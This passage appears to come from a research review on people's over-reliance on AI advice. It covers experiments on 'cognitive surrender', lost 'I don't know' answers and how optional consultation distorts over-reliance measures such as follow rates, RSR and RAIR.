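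People rejected only about 10% of the other 28 predictions at every time limit, so extra time did not simply make them more likely to disagree with the AI. About seven of those 28 were also wrong, so people must have followed most of the AI's natural mistakes however long they had. More time seems to help people reject a mistake only when they know enough to recognise it.

A second experiment, with 479 people, supports this. All of the AI's mistakes in this experiment were natural ones. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people were 37.5% accurate with 25 seconds and 36.4% accurate with about 18 seconds. Accuracy rose to 43.8% when people had 25 seconds and a label showing that the AI's confidence was low. No group saw the label without the extra time, so the label alone may account for the whole increase. People who had 25 seconds and no AI were 61.8% accurate on the same kind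 of items, so extra time was far from enough to undo the effect of wrong advice.

Language models give people more ways to spend time without checking anything. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people who read propaganda-style explanations were the slowest but no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and pauses of 77 people working with a version of GPT-4 whose answers contained planted errors. One task was to rank 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert. Only people with high over-reliance took long pauses before prompting the model. Some of them had doubts and questioned the model, but accepted its mistakes after it defended them.

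Time spent reading the task before using the model was a better sign, since this pattern never appeared in the groups with high over-reliance in the article-summary and trip-planning tasks. Liu and colleagues found both patterns by searching through 154 groups of similar behaviour, and the one with long pauses covers only nine people, so both need testing on new participants. The patterns suggest that software could detect over-reliance better by tracking what people do with their time than by measuring how much time they take.

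### What answering first gains and costs

The best-known way to slow people down is to require them to answer before they see the AI's advice. They can then compare their own answer with the AI's, and employers and researchers can see when the advice changed a person's answer. Designers call this requirement a cognitive forcing function, meaning a feature that makes people think before they can accept advice.

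The evidence that such features reduce over-reliance is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that earlier research found they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. It also cites an experiment with 373 participants, on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such features failed to reduce bias. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which such features may have made bias worse.

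One possible reason is that people become attached to their first answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding a language model's output until an accountant has recorded an estimate, the evidence for it and their confidence in it. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or strengthen a mistaken first estimate. Someone who has just written down reasons for a wrong answer may be harder to correct.

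Everett and colleagues' trial of physicians suggests that this drawback can be real. According to *From Tool to Teammate*, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first and those who saw it second did not differ significantly in their overall scores. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

Answering first looked better in the alien puzzles than in this trial, possibly because more of the advice in the puzzles was poor. Answering first, like showing evidence instead of a verdict, helps only when enough of the advice is bad. In the puzzles, 40% of the recommendations were not the best option. In the trial, the AI alone had the highest average score, so a clinician who deferred to it usually did better.

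The extra time also helps less for some people and tasks than for others. Swaroop and colleagues therefore suggest requiring an answer before showing the model's advice only for people who tend to over-rely, and only on hard tasks. An employer could identify these people by giving staff a few tasks with known answers and some deliberately wrong advice. Identifying the hard tasks is more difficult, because a model's confidence can be high even when its answer is wrong.

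## When people may choose whether to ask the model

In most of the experiments so far, people saw the model's advice without having to ask for it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments in which participants could choose whether to ask the model. A total of 1,372 people took part, including a small extra online sample.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

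Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people check their first instinct. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge quotes the best-known puzzle of this kind: a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5p. Most people think of 10p, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the two together £1.20.

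Each puzzle came with a chat window running GPT-4o. People could use it as much as they liked or ignore it, and typed in their own final answer. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation. It answered normally on other subjects; Shaw gives Winston Churchill and Pokémon cards as examples in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026).

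Randomly assigning right or wrong advice separates the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the question. Otherwise, a model tends to be wrong on questions that people also find hard, as happened in the dermatology exam. Here, some people got right advice on a puzzle and others got wrong advice on the same puzzle.

Many people would have given the tempting answer without any help, so the next section recalculates over-reliance from these data.

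### Study 1: asking on half the puzzles

In the first experiment, 359 people worked in a university laboratory, 121 of them without AI and 238 with it.

| | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation rate | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Follow rate among those who asked | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Accuracy on all puzzles | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People asked GPT-4o for advice on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice only 13 percentage points more often than wrong advice, although they could have checked most answers with simple arithmetic.

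The accuracy figures include puzzles on which people had the AI, GPT-4o, but didn't use it. People with access to the AI were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and 14 points less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was wrong about half the time, so people with access to it were right on about 51% of puzzles overall, compared with the 46% they would have got right alone.

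By the break-even formula, access to the AI would lower accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than about 64% of puzzles (25.2 / 39.5). This threshold is high because people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so they had more right answers to gain from good advice than to lose from bad advice.

Access to the AI raised confidence more than it raised accuracy. Average confidence was 65.3% among people without AI and 77.0% among people with it. People without AI were overconfident by about 20 points, and people with it by about 26. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident than the others.

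### Study 2: thirty seconds per puzzle

In the second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had as long as they wanted. Everyone could ask GPT-4o on every puzzle except one, chosen at random. Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer.

They also split participants by how often they used the AI. The 315 frequent users asked on at least two puzzles, and the 170 rare users asked once or never.

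| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation rate | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed right advice | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Accuracy on the puzzle without AI | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Accuracy of rare users | 51.5% | 34.0% |
| Accuracy of frequent users, AI right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy of frequent users, AI wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

The time limit did not make people ask more often. People with 30 seconds followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice, so the limit seems to have removed what little discernment they had, though the change was not statistically significant.

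The 30-second limit lowered rare users' accuracy by about 17 points, but frequent users' by only eight or nine. Shaw and Nave conclude that an accurate AI protects people from the effects of time pressure. Even with only 30 seconds, frequent users who got correct advice were far more accurate than rare users with unlimited time.

This comparison is weaker than the one between time limits because people sorted themselves into the two groups. Frequent users trusted AI more and enjoyed effortful thinking less than the other group, though they scored about the same on a short intelligence test. The frequent group also mixes people who asked about everything with people who mostly worked alone, because two requests were enough to count as a frequent user.

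The main results of both experiments leave out decision times, so neither shows how much time the AI saves. Nave told The Capitol Forum that people who surrender to a correct AI will be quicker. That is plausible for these puzzles, but the short tasks in Yu and colleagues' experiment show how easily people overestimate such savings.

### Study 3: pay and feedback

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. Of 450 online participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The other 212 got neither the bonus nor the feedback.

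| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Discernment | 7.6 points | 34.5 points |
| Accuracy on the puzzle without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy, AI right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy, AI wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

(The discernment figures are calculated from the two rows above them.)

People with pay and feedback rejected wrong advice twice as often as people without them, and did not become more suspicious of right advice. Few of the changes tested in earlier experiments improved discernment this much. Even so, people followed more than half of the wrong advice they saw.

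Pay and feedback did not clearly reduce the harm from wrong advice, though. Compared with having no AI, people were 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong if they had no pay or feedback, and 19 points less accurate if they had both. The difference between those losses could be due to chance. People with pay and feedback also solved many more puzzles on their own, so there were more correct answers that wrong advice could change.

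For the same reason, they gained less from having the AI. Averaged over right and wrong advice, they scored 63.3% with it and 64.2% without it. The group without pay or feedback scored 49.6% with the AI and 42.4% without it.

The experiment can't separate the effects of pay and feedback because the same people got both. Feedback probably accounted for much of the combined effect. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with a language model that had been told which answer to argue for. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to follow a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the right model 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time, so they had not learned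 whether their model was consistently right or wrong.

Feedback may also have helped in a way unrelated to AI. Someone who learns that an obvious answer was wrong will look for the trick in the next puzzle. That would explain why accuracy rose by 22 points even on the puzzle that people had to solve alone.

Neither Google DeepMind's bonus for accurate fact-checking nor Johnson's higher stakes reduced over-reliance. In both cases, people may have wanted to do better but not known which of their answers were wrong. Outside experiments, people rarely get feedback on every answer. A shopper or a doctor may not find out that the AI was wrong until much later, if at all.

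### "Cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave call the behaviour in their experiments "cognitive surrender". They define it as a "tendency to defer judgment, effort, and responsibility" to an AI's output, especially when the output is fluent and confident. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over a specific task but keeps control of the reasoning, as they do when using a calculator.

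The term belongs to a larger theory. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add AI as a System 3, which people can use to support or replace their own thinking.

Surrender was measured using all the cases in which people asked the AI and got a wrong answer. A case counted as surrender if the person gave the same wrong answer, and as offloading if the person gave the right answer. Across the three experiments, 73.2% of these cases were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. In the other 7.1%, people rejected the AI's answer but were still wrong.

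These labels describe how people thought, but the data show only what they answered. Someone might work on the bat-and-ball problem for a minute, settle on 10p, then ask GPT-4o and get the same answer. Shaw and Nave would count that as surrender, even though the person thought about the problem. Similarly, someone who asks out of curiosity and ignores the reply has not offloaded anything.

The rise in confidence is better evidence that people did not examine the advice closely. But people also have some reason to feel more confident when a usually reliable source agrees with an answer they reached alone.

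Studies consistently find that people who trust AI more are more likely to follow it when it is wrong. People who enjoy effortful thinking and those who did better on an intelligence test were less affected by wrong advice.

Shaw and Nave concede that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational." If an AI is more accurate than the person asking, deferring to it may be the best policy. Nave told The Capitol Forum that if the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it."

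This concession applies to their own participants too. Nobody told them that the AI would be wrong half the time. A person who solves 46% of such puzzles alone and can't check the answers should follow any adviser who is right more often than that. The puzzles are easy to check, which weakens this defence of following the AI, but in the first two experiments participants earned nothing extra for being right. As in the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people may have decided that checking wasn't worth the effort.

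### Film questions and "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave did not measure how often people would rather give no answer. Being able to decline matters when a wrong answer is worse than none, as it often is in medicine or law. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants to test whether people decline to answer less often when they can ask an AI.

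Everyone got the same six questions about details in films and could always decline to answer. One asked what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that were unlikely to appear in online text, so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would produce a made-up answer. Its answers to the Monica question on different occasions were two different Fiats and an Alfa Romeo, but she drives a Toyota in the film.

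In the first experiment, people could click to send the question to the model. Some requests failed, so in the later experiments they saw one of three replies that the researchers had saved for each question.

People without AI said "I don't know" to 36% of the questions in the first experiment and 44% in the second. For people who could ask the AI, the figures were 6% and 3%.

The third experiment, which the paper calls Study 2, added money and a confidence rating. Half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". The others had no money at stake.

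| | No AI, no stakes | AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said "I don't know" | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Accuracy | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Confidence (out of 100) | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |
| Consultation rate | – | 91% | – | 82% |

(The consultation rates are calculated from the average number of requests.)

When nothing was at stake, people without AI had a confidence of 30 out of 100 and got 28% of their answers right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. People with AI were far more confident but were right only a third as often.

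Adding stakes lowered the consultation rate from 91% to 82% and raised accuracy, but hardly anyone went back to saying "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that stakes would make people say this more often and that access to AI would weaken the effect. None of their three experiments with stakes showed any sign of this weakening.

They suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people think they know enough to respond. The confidence ratings point to a simpler explanation, that people mistakenly believed the model. With 10 cents to win or lose, answering pays if the answer is more likely right than wrong. People with AI rated their confidence at 73.5 on average, so answering was reasonable given what they believed. If their threshold had fallen, they should have answered with less confidence than people without AI, but they were twice as confident.

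The drop in right answers is the clearest evidence of harm, because saying "I don't know" less often can't by itself cause such a drop. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people gave up right answers they knew, or could have reached, for the model's wrong ones.

However, many of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses. The researchers accepted green, brown or blue as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and "a car" as Monica's vehicle. Someone who didn't know the answer could easily guess either one. Someone who copied the name of the wrong car from the model scored nothing, so the marking favoured vague answers over precise ones.

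Two of the 18 saved replies matched answers that the researchers accepted, one for the green turtle and one for a football team's white kit. Someone who copied every reply would therefore score about 11%, close to the score of people who had AI and no stakes.

### Advice on request and advice by default

Shaw argued in an interview for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) that showing people an AI's answer differs from letting them decide whether to consult it. The last two experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues allow a rough comparison. In Study 3, people saw the model's reply only if they asked for it. In Study 4, the reply appeared automatically with every question, much as AI summaries now appear above search results. Both experiments included a reminder of the stakes on every question and left out the confidence ratings.

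| | Accuracy, on request | "I don't know", on request | Accuracy, by default | "I don't know", by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 27.8% | 31.7% | 27.1% | 34.5% |
| AI, no stakes | 10.5% | 1.7% | 7.2% | 1.2% |
| No AI, stakes | 26.9% | 40.7% | 27.1% | 39.3% |
| AI, stakes | 16.0% | 7.8% | 14.3% | 7.1% |

People were slightly less accurate when the advice appeared by default, and about equally unwilling to say "I don't know". The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two experiments, so small differences between the columns could come from differences between participants. The groups without AI did almost equally well in both experiments, which suggests that the participants were similar.

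Having to ask made little difference because people asked most of the time. In Study 3, they consulted the model 88% of the time without stakes and 76% with them. If people who asked did as badly as those who saw the advice by default, and people who didn't ask did as well as those without AI, accuracy with advice on request would be 9.7% without stakes and 17.4% with them. This is close to the actual 10.5% and 16.0%. On these questions, having the choice seems to have improved accuracy only when people didn't ask.

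Letting people choose whether to ask the model should matter more when they ask less often. Shaw and Nave's participants consulted the AI on only about half of the puzzles, possibly because they could work out an answer themselves, which people can't do when asked what car a film character drives. They also had to write to a chatbot, while people answering the film questions could get help with one click.

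When the advice appeared by default, people could not avoid it by asking less, yet stakes still doubled accuracy from 7.2% to 14.3%. So stakes must also make people reject some of the advice they see. (Marcoccia and colleagues write in one place that stakes helped only when AI was unavailable, but their results show the opposite.)

People who rejected the advice were still a minority. When money was at stake and people could choose whether to ask for advice, they answered about 76% of the questions wrong and 16% right. Under the payment rule, this works out to an average loss of 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI and nothing for anyone who answered "I don't know" every time.

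### What misleading questions can show

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results can't reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the model was almost always wrong. But participants' decision to rely on it could still have been sensible, even though it led to wrong answers. They had no feedback to show them that the model was unreliable on these questions, and they may have found similar tools accurate in the past. A person who follows a good general rule, such as trusting an AI on simple facts, will do badly on questions chosen to break that rule.

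Questions designed to mislead are still useful, because they show what people do when a model is wrong and nothing alerts them. People would have rejected far more of the advice about films if they could reliably tell when an answer is invented. In both sets of experiments, most people didn't notice the model's errors, and they felt more confident than people without AI.

The researchers set how often the AI was wrong, as in some other experiments, so the results don't show how often AI leads people to wrong answers in ordinary use. Shaw told Dolan that the puzzle experiments are not "a complete map of AI use in the wild".

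The kind of errors a model makes matters as well as their number. GPT-4o's wrong answers to the puzzles were the ones people were already inclined to give, so they were probably harder to notice than typical mistakes. But they did less harm than equally convincing wrong answers that nobody would have reached alone.

With a better model, the same behaviour could improve accuracy. Marcoccia and colleagues also put their film questions to several leading models. In the replies they print, GPT-5.5 answered five of the six acceptably, missing only the question about Monica's car. Someone who copied those replies would score 83%, compared with about 28% for people without AI. They would also say "I don't know" less often, and the answers they gave instead would usually be correct. Marcoccia and colleagues say they have not tested whether the use of "I don't know" falls as much when the advice is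 usually correct.

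## How choosing when to ask the model changes over-reliance figures

When people choose whether to ask a model, the same experiment can produce very different figures for over-reliance. One example is Shaw and Nave's first experiment, in which people solved puzzles with an optional assistant that was randomly right or wrong.

### Four figures from one experiment

| Figure | Calculation | Question it answers |
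|---|---|---|
| 79.8% | As reported | When people ask and get wrong advice, how often do they follow it? |
| 42% | 52.8% × 79.8% | Out of all puzzles with wrong advice on offer, on how many do people ask for it and follow it? |
| 14 points | 45.8% − 31.5% | How much accuracy do people lose by having the assistant available when it is wrong? |
| 27 points | 14.3 / 0.528 | How much accuracy do they lose each time they ask and get wrong advice? |

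(The last three rows are calculated from Shaw and Nave's results.)

A designer testing whether a warning next to the answer makes people more careful would use the 79.8% figure. The 42% figure is the share of the assistant's mistakes that end up in people's work. An employer deciding whether to provide the assistant needs both the 14-point loss when it is wrong and the 25-point gain when it is right. Someone deciding whether to ask needs the 27-point loss per request from wrong advice and the matching gain from right advice, which is 25.2 / 0.544, or about 46 points per request.

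The figures per request assume that people who have the assistant but don't ask it for help do as well as they would have done without it. The whole loss can be attributed to the puzzles on which people asked only if this assumption holds.

The results for puzzles with right advice are a check on this. People asked for advice on 54.4% of these puzzles and followed it 92.7% of the time, which gave them right answers on 50.4% of the puzzles. Their total accuracy was 71.0%, so the other 20.6 points came from the 45.6% of puzzles where they didn't ask. They therefore got about 45% of those right, very close to the 45.8% scored by people who had no assistant.

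Shaw and Nave's third experiment supports the same conclusion. Participants who asked the model at most once got 44.7% of the puzzles right without pay or feedback and 64.6% with both. On the one puzzle where nobody could ask the model, the two groups' accuracy was 42.4% and 64.2%.

These matches don't prove the assumption, because people chose when to ask. If they skipped the assistant on puzzles they found easy, they should have scored above 45.8% on them. Scoring the same could mean that having help nearby made them careless enough to cancel out that advantage. Something similar may have happened in Bentegeac and colleagues' trial of kidney cases, where physicians who knew that GPT-5's suggestion was coming gave worse first answers than physicians who had no help. Asking about one puzzle might also teach people to look for the trick in the next, even if they solve that one alone.

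*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which having a language model available made no difference to learning on average. That average includes people who used the model well, people who used it badly and people who ignored it, so it doesn't settle how using the model affects learning.

The 27-point estimate would change little if the assumption were slightly wrong. If an unopened assistant lowered accuracy by five points on the puzzles people solved alone, that would account for 2.4 of the 14.3 points, and the loss per request would fall to about 23 points.

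### Mistakes people would have made anyway

If the assumption holds, people would have got about 46% of the puzzles they asked about right on their own. After wrong advice, they got about 19% right. So for every 100 requests that returned wrong advice, people gave about 81 wrong answers, but they would have given about 54 without asking. The errors they would have made anyway explain most of the gap between the 79.8% and the 27 points.

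The same numbers give a rough equivalent of 100% minus RSR, although nobody answered before asking the model. With wrong advice, people lost 27 of the 46 right answers they would otherwise have given, or about 58%. This figure, rather than the 79.8%, is the one to compare with the 35% of right answers that dermatologists gave up in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues. The 79.8% would make the puzzle solvers look more than twice as gullible as the dermatologists, mainly because it includes shared mistakes. The 58% is a minimum, because if wrong advice prompted some people to find the right answer, others must have lost more.

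Follow rates also leave out what happens after people reject advice. Under Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit, people who rejected a wrong answer from the model were more than twice as likely to submit another wrong answer as the right one. With pay and feedback, they were about seven times as likely to submit the right answer as another wrong one.

### Who asks, and about what

People tend to ask for advice when they are unsure of themselves. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, had 200 Americans plan four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment event. Participants could click a button to get advice from GPT-4. Requests were associated with lower confidence in one's own planning and higher confidence in the AI's. If people ask mostly about tasks they find hard, they see most of the wrong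 advice on the tasks where they are least able to recognise it, and the follow rate rises.

This doesn't seem to have happened with Shaw and Nave's puzzles. By the calculation above, people working alone would have scored about the same on the puzzles they asked about (46%) as on the ones they didn't (45%). A likely reason is that these puzzles don't look hard, so someone who is sure that the ball costs 10p sees no need to ask.

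Trust in AI did affect who asked. For each additional standard deviation of trust, the odds of asking were 1.6 times as high and, among people who asked, the odds of following wrong advice were 3.5 times as high. The 79.8% figure therefore gives extra weight to the people most likely to follow wrong advice.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of the participants trust AI, ask on 80% of puzzles and follow 90% of the wrong advice they see. The other half ask on 25% of puzzles and follow 50% of the wrong advice they see. Together they ask on about 53% of puzzles and follow 80% of the wrong advice they see, which is similar to the experiment's results. If everyone saw the advice on every puzzle, they would follow 70% of the wrong advice.

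Shaw and Nave describe a "dose–response relationship" in which the more often people used the assistant, the more closely their accuracy tracked the assistant's. But people chose how often to ask, rather than having researchers set the dose as in a drug trial, so the pattern combines the effect of asking more with differences between people who ask often and people who rarely do.

Incentives can also affect over-reliance figures by changing who asks the model. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people with pay and feedback rejected wrong advice about twice as often as people without them, but that comparison covers only puzzles on which people asked. If pay and feedback changed who asked, or which puzzles they asked about, some of the improvement may not reflect better judgement. The accuracy comparison, which covers every puzzle, showed no clear reduction in the harm from wrong advice.

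Other experiments have found such changes. In one of the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, higher stakes made people ask less often. Feedback can also change what people ask for. In an experiment by Maier and colleagues, 704 people did fraction arithmetic with an assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Giving some participants feedback on how much help they had requested and what it meant for their learning roughly halved their odds of requesting a complete answer. A points system that rewarded using less help had no detectable effect. Comparing how people with and without feedback handled complete answers would therefore mean comparing different people on different problems.

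### The same judgement with a different figure

In this hypothetical example, the model is wrong on 100 puzzles, 50 easy and 50 hard. Working alone, a person gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. When they see the model's wrong answer, they follow it on 20% of the easy puzzles and 80% of the hard ones, and answer the rest correctly. Only the choice of when to ask the model changes.

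| Person asks about | Wrong advice seen | Wrong advice followed | Over-reliance (follow rate) | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 60 |
| Everything | 100 | 50 | 50% | 50 |
| Hard puzzles only | 50 | 40 | 80% | 55 |
| Easy puzzles only | 50 | 10 | 20% | 55 |

If a person who used to ask the model about every puzzle starts asking only about hard ones, their over-reliance figure rises from 50% to 80%, even though they copy fewer wrong answers and get more puzzles right. If they instead ask only about easy puzzles, perhaps to confirm an answer, the figure falls to 20%. The person loses five right answers in both cases, so the harm is the same despite the different figures.

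Discernment changes too. If the person follows right advice 95% of the time on both kinds of puzzle, their discernment is 45 points when they ask about everything, 15 when they ask only about hard puzzles and 75 when they ask only about easy ones.

Measured over-reliance can rise when people's judgement improves. Suppose a training course cuts the follow rate for wrong advice to 15% on easy puzzles and 70% on hard ones, and also teaches people to ask only about hard ones. Measured over-reliance rises from 50% to 70% because it now covers only hard puzzles, and a study that reported just this figure would wrongly conclude that the course had backfired.

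Asking only when unsure is also sensible, because correct advice from the model raises accuracy from 30% to 95% on the hard puzzles but only from 90% to 95% on the easy ones. The follow rate therefore looks worst for people who ask only about the puzzles where help improves accuracy most.

### What RAIR and RSR fix

RSR leaves out the mistakes people would have made anyway. In the invented example, a person who asks about everything gives up 10 of 60 right first answers, or 17%. The share is 33% if they ask only about hard puzzles and 11% if they ask only about easy ones. This gap is much narrower than the one between 80% and 20%, but the share is still three times as high for someone who asks only about hard puzzles as for someone who asks only about easy ones.

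Researchers also have to decide how to count cases where the person never asked the model. The standard formulas, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces, don't cover these cases. Leaving them out gives the 33% and 11% above. Counting them as cases where the person kept a right answer gives 5 out of 60, or 8%, for both ways of asking, which correctly shows that the harm is equal. But this method also gives a perfect RSR to someone who never opens the assistant.

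Few cases qualify for RSR, and letting people choose when to ask leaves even fewer. The dermatologists' RSR of 64.6% is based on 48 of their 736 decisions, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points if the cases are independent. If they had asked about only half of the questions, around 24 cases would remain and the margin would be about 19 points. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, each person with the assistant was given seven puzzles. On average, there would have been fewer than one puzzle per person where they asked, got wrong advice and would have been right alone, so RSR would often be impossible to calculate for an individual.

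RAIR can mislead on its own, just as RSR can. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations based on features of the case, but a lower RSR than no explanation. Anyone who saw only RAIR would think the examples had helped. Raees and Papangelis write that little research has examined whether such measures are valid across fields.

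Both measures need a person's first answer, and collecting it also changes when people ask the model. Someone who has already solved a puzzle has less reason to ask, and if they do ask, they use the model to check their answer rather than to get one.

### Comparing people with a rational decision-maker

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Wu and colleagues, defines over-reliance as choosing the model's answer more often than a perfectly rational decision-maker would, across all the cases where the person and the model disagree. Following one wrong answer from a usually reliable model isn't over-reliance by this definition.

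The framework has two losses. Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. Each is a fraction of the largest possible gain from combining the two sets of answers, compared with always using the better set.

In the first section's invented set of 100 decisions, the model alone was right 75 times and the person alone 60 times. Someone who always picked the right answer when the two disagreed would get 90 right, so combining them can add at most 15 correct decisions over the model alone.

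1. The person followed the model in 27 of 45 disagreements. The ideal number was 30, because the model was right in 30 of them.
2. With only 27 switches, the best possible score is 87. Reliance loss is (90 − 87) / 15, or 20%.
3. The person actually scored 75. Discrimination loss is (87 − 75) / 15, or 80%.

The person followed the model slightly too rarely, but lost far more by following it at the wrong times. Yet the traditional measure gave them an over-reliance rate of 64%, which suggests they should follow the model less.

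The framework also changes the interpretation of an experiment on law-school admission questions. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

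In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation made no clear difference to their accuracy, but another reanalysis suggests that it did affect their reliance. By the framework's measures, those who answered first followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal but were slightly worse at telling when its recommendation was better than their own prediction.

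The rational benchmark can be too demanding. In the worked example, it is the performance of someone who always knows which answer is right, which no real decision-maker does. The published reanalyses mainly use a similar upper limit, which exaggerates how much people could have gained.

When asking is optional, the bigger problem is that the framework assumes people consult the AI before every decision, so it can't measure whether they asked at the right moments. Researchers could add a third loss for asking when help wasn't worth the time and for not asking when it was, but they would still need to know how people would have answered alone.

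### Clicks, pastes and simulated workflows

Researchers can measure over-reliance without a first answer by recording what people do on screen. Liu and colleagues had participants work with a model that gave planted errors, and found several signs of over-reliance besides the long pauses described earlier. When planning a trip, people with high over-reliance typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute and rarely edited the text. Those with low over-reliance did so one to three times a minute and sometimes revised what they had pasted. When ranking survival items, people with high over-reliance went back to the model for each item, while those with low over-reliance read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves.

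These patterns show how people use a model as they work, which follow rates don't measure. But to link the patterns to over-reliance, Liu and colleagues needed an over-reliance score. For two of their three tasks, the score was the number of planted errors in the person's final text divided by the total number planted. The trip task had 20 planted errors, and the model gave each one only when someone asked about the relevant topic. A person who asked little could therefore score low without checking anything. The 42% and the 79.8% differ in the same way.

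The instructions also told participants to use the model, and warned that they might be paid less if they didn't take the work seriously. Liu and colleagues concede that frequent copying may reflect a deadline or low motivation, and that they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance.

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, instead estimate how much work a person hands over. Software turns a screen recording into a list of steps. GPT-5.2 then replaces each AI-assisted step with the steps an average person would have taken without AI. If the real workflow has n steps and the simulated one has m, then

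offloading score = (m − n) / m

Suppose someone builds a web page in eight steps, two of them with AI. If those two would have taken six steps by hand, the simulated workflow has 12 steps, and the score is 4/12, or 33%.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 freelance developers, who built web applications with any AI tools they liked. The score averaged 0.451 for developers who had one hour and 0.308 for those who had four, a significant difference in the direction the researchers expected. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of their code that came from AI, the time they spent with AI tools or their own ratings of their mental effort.

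However, a simpler measure did distinguish the groups. AI-assisted steps made up 16.4% of the workflow for the group with one hour and 9.7% for the group with four, also a significant difference. This measure is close to a consultation rate and can be calculated without simulation.

The score depends heavily on how many manual steps GPT-5.2 simulates for each assisted step. Developers with one hour took about 150 steps on average, 17 of them with AI. A score of 0.45 implies that each assisted step replaced about eight manual ones. If GPT-5.2 had simulated four instead, the score would have been about 0.25. These are rough calculations from averages, but they show that the simulated steps matter as much as the developer's behaviour. People rated more than 85% of a sample of the simulated steps as plausible, though.

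Offloading Score covers the whole job, including the parts people do without AI, not only the moments when they asked. But it measures how much work people delegated, and delegating work to a model that does it correctly isn't over-reliance. It also doesn't show why people asked. Because the simulated person is an average one, a beginner who asks because they can't write the code gets the same score as an expert who asks to save typing.

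Padmakumar and colleagues suggest setting a threshold for over-reliance by comparing the score with how well developers understood their finished code. Across all 40 developers the correlation was −0.145, which could easily be chance. It strengthened to −0.44 only after they excluded a group with high scores and good understanding, and removing people who don't fit a pattern will always make it look stronger. Some of that group said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, so the exclusion may be reasonable, but it needs testing on other developers.

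### Randomizing who gets advice

Random assignment deals with selection more directly. Shaw and Nave randomly gave the assistant to some people and not others, so the two groups can be compared fairly regardless of who chose to ask it. The 14-point loss in accuracy measures the effect of having access, but not how well people judge the advice.

Researchers can also decide at random who receives advice, as Colombatto and colleagues did in a second study, where the AI advised participants on planning an event. Receiving the advice raised participants' confidence in themselves as well as in the AI. In the first study, where participants chose whether to get advice, it was those who declined it who became more confident in themselves. Comparing people who asked for advice with people who didn't would therefore have missed the effect of advice on self-confidence.

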